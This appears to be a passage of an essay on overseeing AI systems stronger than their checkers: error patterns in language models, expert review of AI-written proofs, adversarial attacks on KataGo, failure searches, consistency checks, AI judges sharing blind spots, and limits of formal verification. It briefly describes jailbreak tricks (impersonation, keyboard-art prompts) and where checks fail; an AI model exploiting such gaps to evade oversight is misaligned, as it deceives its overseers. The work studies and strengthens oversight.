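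The difference is large on long tasks. Suppose that a person and a model both complete half of one-hour tasks, and that success follows a Weibull curve, a standard formula for how long things last before they fail. The person would then complete about 21 per cent of ten-hour tasks and the model about 3 per cent. Anyone who judged the model by its performance on short tasks, as they might judge a new colleague, would expect too much of it on long ones.

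### Errors that people make too

People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. For example, many people accept the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because cows also need water and are not flowers.

In about 8 per cent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the model made a related mistake. It gave the textbook answer to a famous riddle whose crucial detail had been changed, or it accepted a false premise. Some of the human participants did the same. Three out of four named a real treaty when a question asked about an event that had never happened.

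Schneier and Sanders also point out that some odd behaviour of language models is familiar from people. Small changes of wording alter a model's answers, just as they alter the results of opinion polls. People can sometimes talk a model into breaking its rules by claiming to be someone else or saying that the request is a joke, which are old tricks of con artists. Other tricks that work on models, such as spelling out a dangerous request in letters drawn with keyboard symbols, would never work on a person.

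*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that errors were concentrated in questions that require Bayesian reasoning, or updating a probability given new evidence. People are known to struggle with this too. Different models gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. Overlapping training data could explain this, but the researchers could not identify the cause.

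Mathematical reasoning supplies an example of a very ordinary slip. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, describe a flawed solution to an olympiad problem that depends on the equation

$$r^k + r^{k-1} + \cdots + r - k = 0$$

One root is $r = 1$, and the solution included the false claim that all the others have an absolute value below 1. For $k = 2$, the equation becomes $(r-1)(r+2) = 0$, whose other root is −2. The argument had shown only that no other root has an absolute value of exactly 1, and all of them have absolute values above 1. The rest of that case relied on the false claim. A student could easily have made this mistake, and a reader who tried the smallest case would have found it.

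Similar wrong answers can have different causes, so these cases do not show that models reason as people do. Whatever the cause, the resemblance matters for oversight. A doctor who is weak at Bayesian reasoning may well accept a model's wrong risk estimate, since the doctor would have made the same one. A miscounted row of mugs is a stranger error, but almost anyone who looks at the picture can correct it.

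### Repeatable errors and random ones

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Some errors occur on every attempt and others only occasionally, and the two kinds require different checks.

Two hypothetical models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and are wrong 30 per cent of the time. The steady model always fails the same 30 questions, while the erratic model has a 30 per cent chance of failing any question on each attempt. Taking the majority answer from five attempts at every question lowers the erratic model's error rate to 16 per cent, and 25 attempts lower it to about 2 per cent. The steady model's error rate stays at 30 per cent regardless of the number of attempts. But if the 30 questions it fails have something in common, an overseer can learn to recognise them, as Go players learned to recognise loops.

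Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far real models resemble one or the other. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. With squared error, this share is 0 for the imaginary steady model and 0.7 for the erratic one.

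Errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could have explained the result. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were clearly more random.

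Larger models' errors were less random on easy questions. On the hardest questions, randomness stayed the same or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged, as the theory predicts. Averaging cannot help once a model has taken an action such as sending an email or deleting a file. The models tested date from 2025, so the exact levels may have changed.

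The results of Kelly and colleagues give a more recent check, at least for easy questions. Their figures for one try and for four tries imply how often three more attempts would also fail after a first wrong answer:

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Three more tries also fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 59% |
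| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52% |

As the last column shows, more than half of the wrong answers would be followed by wrong answers on all three further attempts, and for GPT-6.2 Astra nearly all of them would. If errors were random and equally likely on every question, these shares would be close to zero for all six models. Astra's result fits the finding that stronger models' errors on easy questions are less random, but GPT-6.2 Sol is almost as accurate and shows no such pattern. Asking again can still help when the wrong answers differ, because the user can see from the disagreement that something is wrong.

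Repeatable errors help human overseers only if they can see what the errors have in common. In one group of four spatial questions, all intended to be equally hard, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined. Someone who had seen a model solve those three would have no reason to expect it to fail the fourth. Objects that partly hide one another are a more helpful clue, since they were involved in about 16 per cent of the failures.

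Results from practical work are mixed. *Beyond accuracy* had twelve models carry out a medical assessment task three times each, and several were flawless on one run and failed completely on another. A buyer who tested them only once might have ranked them among the best. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave seven models large programming tasks. Of the 699 combinations of model and task, only 26 earned full marks on every run and 14 earned nothing on every run. Most of the rest presumably reflect both luck and partial success, since a model that earned half marks every time would also fall between the two groups.

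### Experts checking AI-written proofs and code

In the examples so far, somebody already knew the right answer. Research mathematics is a harder test of oversight, because the checker has to find out whether the argument works. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs faster than people could review them. Liu says verification is the step that takes the most effort.

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 reviews of ten results that OpenAI had announced in August. The reviewers found no confirmed error in any main result. A computer had also checked versions of these proofs, so there may have been few errors to find.

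Even so, the reviews show how checking can go wrong. One reviewer reported that a condition in a proof about quantum information was reversed. Software had dropped a bar over a symbol while extracting the text from a PDF, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the reviewer withdrew it after looking at the original. On another proof, one reviewer asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because several steps were too compressed to verify. Three of the ten results had only one review each. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish a confirmed error from a gap in the proof, an omitted step that a reader can fill in, and checking that did not go deep enough.

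On 6 October OpenAI published a much larger set of 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Liu traces the withdrawals to a sign error and adds that OpenAI soon revised fourteen other manuscripts. About half of the manuscripts were unverified when published, so the small number of withdrawals is weak evidence of how many errors remained.

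OSVerify, a checking program that Liu's group develops, found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these mistakes, although the papers' main conclusions held after revision. Liu has an interest in showing that the program works, but experts confirmed the mistakes, which makes the result hard to dismiss.

Experts can evidently recognise such errors once something points them out. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 errors in AI-written proofs, and experts agreed with 26. In the other three cases, the judge had compared a correct proof with a longer one and thought the shorter proof was missing a case that it did not need. When the AI tried the 26 faulty proofs again, it succeeded every time. Those errors were apparently erratic, and another attempt could fix them, unlike most of the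 errors GPT-6.2 Astra made on easy questions.

An error is probably much slower to find when nothing points to it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) explains that language models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still contain a fundamental flaw that takes an expert a long time to find. The flaw can be a common human mistake, such as a sign error or an unjustified step, but the reader doesn't get the clumsy notation or hesitant passage that might have shown where a human author was struggling.

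In a case Liu describes, an AI system took between half an hour and an hour to write a manuscript that unified two problems about networks and billiards, and it later improved some of the results. The two mathematicians in charge then spent several days simplifying and clarifying the proof, with help from another model. That work included more than checking, so verification alone could have taken less time.

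Reading a model's step-by-step reasoning may not speed up the search. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people tried to identify which parts of such a text had influenced a later part. They were right 29 per cent of the time on average, and nobody was right more than half the time. A scientific or technical education made no difference. This matters less for a finished proof, which can be checked without knowing how the model arrived at it, than for a recommendation that the reader cannot check directly.

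Nobody appears to have published what share of the errors in current AI-written proofs experts catch unaided, or how long they take to find each one. There is even less evidence on code. Researchers usually grade programs with automatic tests, as Hägele and colleagues did, and the results don't show whether a human reviewer would have noticed the bug.

Measuring a catch rate requires proofs or programs with known errors. Planting them is easy, but *K2-Horizon* warns that planted errors can be ones that would not arise in practice. The errors found in OpenAI's preprints would make a fairer test. Researchers could give the original versions, mixed with sound proofs, to mathematicians who had not seen the corrections, and record what they found and how long it took.

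## Methods for finding errors that human checkers would miss

A method that shows people where to look can help them find errors made by a machine much stronger than they are. Experts agreed with 26 of the 29 errors that an AI judge flagged in AI-written proofs, and an amateur Go player can see that a ring of stones is in danger once somebody points to it. Researchers have trained attackers against AI systems, compared a system's answers with one another, consulted a second system, used computers to check proofs, and studied what systems have learned. These methods don't require a person who can outplay the machine, but each depends on something else that may be missing or wrong.

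### Trained attackers

An attacker needs a copy of the engine to play against and a rule that decides who won, and both are easy to get in Go. KataGo had been available to download since 2019, and developers knew that loops of stones confused such networks. But nobody had turned this weakness into a reliable way of winning until Wang and colleagues trained a player to beat KataGo by any legal means. The training took 2,223 processor-days, or about three weeks on 100 processors.

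Ordinary use is a poor way to find such errors. Wu estimates that large loops whose safety is in doubt come up in fewer than one in 1,000 natural games. Someone who played ten games a week would see at most about one every two years, and might not notice the error, since the engine could misjudge the loop and still win. People who are trying to play well are also unlikely to find the loop attack, because it begins with moves so poor that KataGo soon puts its chance of winning above 90 per cent. A player who reviewed the game with KataGo would see those moves marked as mistakes.

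The attacker's training rewarded winning, so it reinforced whatever worked against KataGo, even moves that looked bad. KataGo's network stayed fixed, so a trick that worked once would keep working while the attacker refined it. A person who tries something odd against a human opponent seldom gets thousands of chances to repeat it.

A successful attack leaves a game record that anyone can replay, but a failed attack is much harder to interpret. After Wang and colleagues repaired KataGo's passing, the first attacker lost all 1,000 test games. A player with a 0.3 per cent chance of winning each game would lose 1,000 in a row only about 5 per cent of the time, since $0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$, so the result is good evidence that this attacker's chance was below 0.3 per cent. It is not evidence about other attackers, and the next one beat the same repaired engine in 95.7 per cent of games.

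Tseng and colleagues suggest that later defences may have narrowed the range of attacks that work, because the attackers' win rates fell. But the rates would also fall if the range were just as wide and the attackers had become stuck before finding attacks that work. A tester could partly separate these explanations by running the same attacker, with the same budget, against an old version of KataGo known to be vulnerable. If it missed the loops there too, its failure against the new version would be little evidence that the range had narrowed.

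The method is also hard to use outside games. An attacker may need millions of attempts, which a hospital or a bank could allow only in a simulation. The simulation would have to reproduce the situations in which the real system fails.

### Searching for many different failures

Once an attacker has found one reliable trick, training does little to push it toward another. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack only because they restarted training from a point before loops had become the main method. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) designed MADRID, a search that collects many different failures. They tested it on TiZero, a program that plays simulated eleven-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computer cluster and clearly outperformed earlier programs.

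MADRID needs a simulator that can start play from any arrangement of the players, and a set of reference players to compare with the program under test. Samvelyan and colleagues used 51 reference players, of which 48 were versions of TiZero saved during its training and three were simple bots supplied with the simulator. The search divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is. For every combination of cell and reference player, it stores the arrangement on which TiZero has done worst by comparison. After filling some cells with random arrangements, it repeats four steps:

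1. It picks a stored arrangement and the reference player that goes with it.
2. It moves the ball and the players by small random amounts.
3. It plays the new arrangement with the reference player against TiZero, and again with TiZero against a copy of itself.
4. It stores the new arrangement if the cell is empty or if TiZero did worse than on the arrangement already there.

The score for an arrangement $\theta$ is an estimate of regret, which is how much better the reference player $\pi_R$ does than TiZero, $\pi_T$, against the same opponent:

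$$\text{regret}(\theta) = V_\theta(\pi_R,\pi_T) - V_\theta(\pi_T,\pi_T)$$

$V$ is 1 if the first side scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if there is no goal within 128 time steps. The regret is 1 if the reference player scores from a position where TiZero could not, and 2 if the reference player scores from a position where TiZero concedes to its own copy. The search averages four repetitions because the simulator is partly random. The worst arrangement in one published grid had a regret of 1.75.

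TiZero did slightly better than the reference players on random arrangements. But a nominally weaker player did better than TiZero on about 90 per cent of the arrangements the search ended up with. The reference players scored against TiZero about 70 per cent of the time.

Any football fan would recognise some of these failures. TiZero passed to teammates who were offside, and from some positions it shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an opponent who walked with the ball got past three defenders and scored. Other failures were less obvious, such as shooting from a narrow angle when a few steps towards the centre would have given a better chance.

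The search takes little compute because it doesn't train a new player. Testing an arrangement takes at most eight short matches, which total 1,024 time steps, or about a third of one full match. But the search can only find a failure where some reference player does better, and nearly all of the reference players were earlier versions of TiZero. If none of them learned to defend against a certain tactic, MADRID would not reveal the gap. The arrangements are also artificial, and some may never arise in a match, so the number of failures does not measure how often TiZero would fail in ordinary play.

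*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) extends the idea to language models, using the search to evolve a varied collection of prompts that lead a model to give undesirable answers. The thesis reports that the method was used to test and improve Meta's Llama 3 models. A person or another model has to judge whether an answer is undesirable, whereas a football simulator registers a goal automatically.

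### Checking a machine's answers against each other

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for errors without knowing the right answers. They asked a model related questions and checked whether its answers were consistent. For example, the chance that a team wins a tournament cannot be higher than the chance that it gets through the first round. A model that gives a higher figure for winning must be wrong about at least one of the two.

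In chess, a tester can check a system's evaluation of a position by comparing it with the evaluation of the mirror image. The tester swaps the colours of all the pieces, flips the board from top to bottom so that pawns still advance the right way, and gives the move to the other side. A white rook on a1, for example, becomes a black rook on a8. The player to move faces the same problem as before, so the evaluation for that player should not change.

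Suppose an engine rates the original position at +0.40 for the player to move, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win), and the mirror image at −0.10. Whatever the true value $v$ is,

$$|0.40 - v| + |{-0.10} - v| \ge 0.50$$

so at least one of the two evaluations is off by 0.25 or more. The check does not show which one.

Fluri and colleagues ran four checks on Leela Chess Zero, set to search 400 positions per evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. Besides mirroring, they rotated and reflected boards without pawns or castling, where direction makes no difference. They also played forced moves, where only one move is legal, and Leela's own recommended moves, neither of which should change the evaluation much. The table shows how often the evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

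| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Differences above 0.5 were rare, but the checks found about 180 among the rotated and reflected boards and about 120 among the recommended moves. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended moving Black's rook to e8 and gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning. After the move, its estimate fell to zero because White could now force checkmate, so the check exposed a losing move as well as a wrong estimate.

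The basic check for contradictions in a chess engine takes one or two extra evaluations per position. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An evolutionary search for positions where Leela contradicts itself found differences above 0.75 between its evaluations in 0.09 per cent of positions, compared with 0.01 per cent for random sampling. Every check also found some positions on which Stockfish failed.

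An overseer could run the same checks while the engine is in use. A large difference after mirroring proves that the engine has made an error somewhere. By contrast, when errors are rare, most of the moves a human overseer flags are good.

Consistency checks miss errors that an engine makes the same way every time. KataGo would probably misjudge a doomed ring of stones just as badly on a rotated board, because the ring would still be there. A check that compares a board containing a ring with one where a single changed stone breaks it does expose the problem. But Wang and colleagues thought of that check only after the attack had revealed that rings mattered.

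Fluri and colleagues also tested language models on questions whose answers nobody could look up. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5-turbo refused a suspect bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. GPT-4's forecasts for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100 per cent, but in 10.9 per cent of pairs the total was off by more than 20 percentage points. When the researchers told it to consider both versions of a question together, that rate fell to 2.9 per cent, but rewording a question then changed the forecast by more than 20 points in 17.3 per cent of cases, up from 12.5 per cent.

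Both models are long out of date, but the last result suggests that developers who train a machine to pass a known set of checks may make its remaining errors harder to find.

### Asking a second machine

A different machine can also raise an alarm without anyone knowing the right answer. Zahavy and colleagues built a team of ten chess players into a single AlphaZero network. The network receives a player's number along with the position and plays differently for each number. Player 0 trains only to win. The others receive a reward that also values being different:

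$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{win}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{different}}$$

The second term rewards a player for putting pieces on squares that its most similar teammate uses less. The reward shrinks to zero once the two players differ by a set amount and becomes a penalty beyond that, so that players do not play worse in order to be different. In common openings, the players chose different moves, all of which grandmasters also play.

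The team plays no more training games in total than a single AlphaZero would. It uses more computation when choosing a move, because every player runs its own search. The searches may recommend different moves, so the system needs a rule for choosing among them. Zahavy and colleagues took the players whose estimates were close to the highest and followed the one with the lowest estimate in that group, to guard against overoptimistic estimates.

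The table compares this rule with an imaginary referee who knows each puzzle's solution and counts the puzzle as solved if any player found it. The figures show the percentage increase in puzzles solved by the team over player 0, with searches of 100 million simulations.

| Puzzle set | Approximate size | Chosen by the rule | Solved by any player |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS | 1,000 | +0.39 | +2.63 |
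| Lichess | 500 | +1.67 | +2.52 |
| Hard Talkchess | 200 | +9.16 | +15.79 |
| Penrose positions and similar | 53 | −0.61 | +4.41 |
| Challenge set | 15 | 0 | +11.1 |

In every set, the players found more solutions than the rule could pick out. The Challenge set is so small that its gain amounts to only one or two puzzles, but the Hard Talkchess result is harder to dismiss. A person might sometimes be a better referee than the rule, since recognising a blocked position as a draw is easier than calculating every line, but the experiments did not include human referees.

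Teams of different players solved more of the Lichess puzzles than the best player did when it ran the same number of separate searches, so the extra solutions did not come just from having more attempts. Training several ordinary AlphaZero networks from different random starting points also produced a useful team, but took several times as much training compute. Even so, there were many puzzles that no player solved.

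Comparing two systems' answers does not reveal a mistake that both make. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all misjudged the loop positions that defeated KataGo, so checking KataGo against any of them could easily have missed the error.

### Whether stronger models make the same mistakes

The same problem affects people who use one language model to check another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

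$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For multiple-choice questions, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answers at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. If every question has $n$ options, and the models give the correct one average probabilities of $a_1$ and $a_2$, then the agreement expected by chance is

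$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{n-1}$$

The version of kappa used earlier for error overlap counts any two wrong answers as agreement. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, which matters for oversight because a disagreement can alert someone. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, with complete confidence in every answer. Then $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653$.

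| Where the errors fall | Same answer on | Kappa | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 20 questions, same wrong answers | 100 questions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same 20 questions, different wrong answers | 80 questions | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Different questions | 60 questions | −0.25 | −0.15 |

When the models get the same questions wrong, comparing their answers reveals every error if the wrong answers differ and none if they match. Kappa is the same in both cases.

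Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models had higher CAPA scores, meaning their mistakes were more alike than their accuracy alone would predict. Models can also make the same mistakes because a question is hard, but similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably explains little of the trend.

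The researchers also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without seeing the reference solutions. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked a smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B's 67 per cent of the time. But the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51 per cent against the smaller Qwen model's 41 per cent.

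A checker with different weaknesses can be useful even if it is a smaller model. In another experiment, larger models learned from the answers of smaller models already trained on the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, above the smaller models' 79.2. The larger models improved most on tasks where their mistakes had differed most from those of the smaller models.

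These results are correlations from models released by early 2025, and the similarity scores come from multiple-choice tests, so current models might behave differently on longer work. Goel and colleagues did not establish why the mistakes converge. Zahavy and colleagues obtained different players by rewarding difference during training. An overseer who picks a second model from another company can't assume it will make different mistakes, and should first measure how often the two models make the same mistakes on questions with known answers.

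### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker can confirm an answer without relying on the judgement of the machine that produced it. Given a precise statement and a proof, it tests whether every step follows by fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or how odd it looks to a person. Chess tablebases and Go endgame solvers offer similar certainty, but only in positions small enough for a computer to work out completely.

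Exact checking can also prove properties of software, for example that a program never crashes with a memory error. Trying to write the proof can uncover bugs, because no valid proof exists for a property that a bug violates. The main obstacle has been the amount of expert labor these proofs require. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. Language models that write formal proofs could reduce that work.

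A correct proof still leaves the question of whether it proves the right thing. Suppose a programmer wants to sort lists of numbers, and a computer confirms that the program's output always satisfies

$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \cdots \le y_n$$

A program that replaces every number with zero also passes. The statement needs a second condition, that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The proof checker will not reveal the omission because the proof is valid.

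The limits of a proof can be easy to overlook. Suppose a proof shows that a program running as a single sequence of instructions cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover larger inputs or a version that runs several sequences at once, and it does not rule out wrong results that cause no crash. Someone told only that the program is "verified" could easily assume that the proof covers these cases too.

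KataGo's passing error illustrates the same gap. A proof that KataGo was winning by human scoring would have been correct, but it would not have prevented the loss under the computer rules.

A person has to check the formal statement being proved, which is usually much shorter than the proof. This is easiest for a famous problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians can compare the formal version with one they have long agreed on. For new software, somebody has to decide what the program should do. An overseer should be especially careful if the same AI system writes both the statement and the proof, since a weaker statement is easier to prove. A good test is to look for a useless program that still meets the requirements, such as one that returns only zeros.

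Many questions have no suitable formal statement. Nobody has written down exactly what makes a group of pixels a coffee mug, so a proof checker cannot confirm how many mugs are in a photograph.

### Teaching people what the machine has learned

An overseer may accept a bad move, or reject a good one because it looks strange. Teaching people more of what the machine knows could reduce these mistaken rejections. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tried this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

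They first had to find something to teach. When AlphaZero chooses a line of play, its search also contains lines it rejected. The researchers compared the network's internal activity along a chosen line ($z_t^+$ after $t$ moves) with its activity along a rejected one ($z_t^-$). They looked for a direction $v$ in that activity that satisfied

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t$$

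A concept, in this method, is a direction in the network's activity. Activity along that direction should be stronger throughout the chosen line, and the direction should be as simple as possible to describe. A concept may correspond to a plan, such as moving pieces across the board to attack on the other side.

Most of the candidates were not worth showing to a grandmaster. The researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and tested whether it then played better in new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The researchers then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because vectors drawn from human games described them as well as vectors from AlphaZero's own games did. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

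Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

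Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoked a pawn move to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king, and without it a later queen sacrifice would lose. The detour seems to waste time, so a reviewer who did not know the idea might well have rejected the move to g5. The same reviewer would almost certainly have rejected the sacrifice.

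The study had only four participants and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Some of the gain could have come from easier puzzles in the second test, or from players learning to expect unusual moves. Schut and colleagues think the second explanation is less likely because players this strong look for such moves all the time. They present the result as a proof of concept.

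The puzzles also counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so they may teach people AlphaZero's mistakes along with its insights. The method doesn't separate the two. Schut and colleagues distinguish knowledge found only in the machine from knowledge found only in people, and they searched for the first kind. An overseer looking for alien errors needs the second kind, which would include how to tell that a ring of Go stones is dead.

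### Reading the network

Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity to see which features of its input it represents. A common method is to train a simple formula to predict from this activity whether a known feature is present, such as a threat in a chess position. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that such formulas recovered many human chess concepts, even though AlphaZero was trained without human games. If the network's activity showed no sign of a human concept that matters in a position, that could be a reason to check its move.

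The parts of a network that matter most to its decisions may be the hardest to describe in human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts such as control of the centre in a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level. They identified these concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

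A researcher who tests for known concepts must also decide in advance what to look for. Because Wang and colleagues already had the attack, they knew to look for channels in KataGo's network that respond to loops.

Tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text could remove the need to name a concept before looking for it. Overseers would still need evidence that the text is accurate, which could come from testing the tools on positions where researchers already know which features the network detects.

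Even an accurate translation may reproduce the network's mistake. If KataGo's network treats a doomed ring as safe, the translation would presumably describe it as safe too. The translation would be more useful if it included the reason. If Wu is right that the network counts a loop's liberties more than once, an overseer could check a tool's report that "this group has 20 liberties", because even a beginner can count the liberties on the board.
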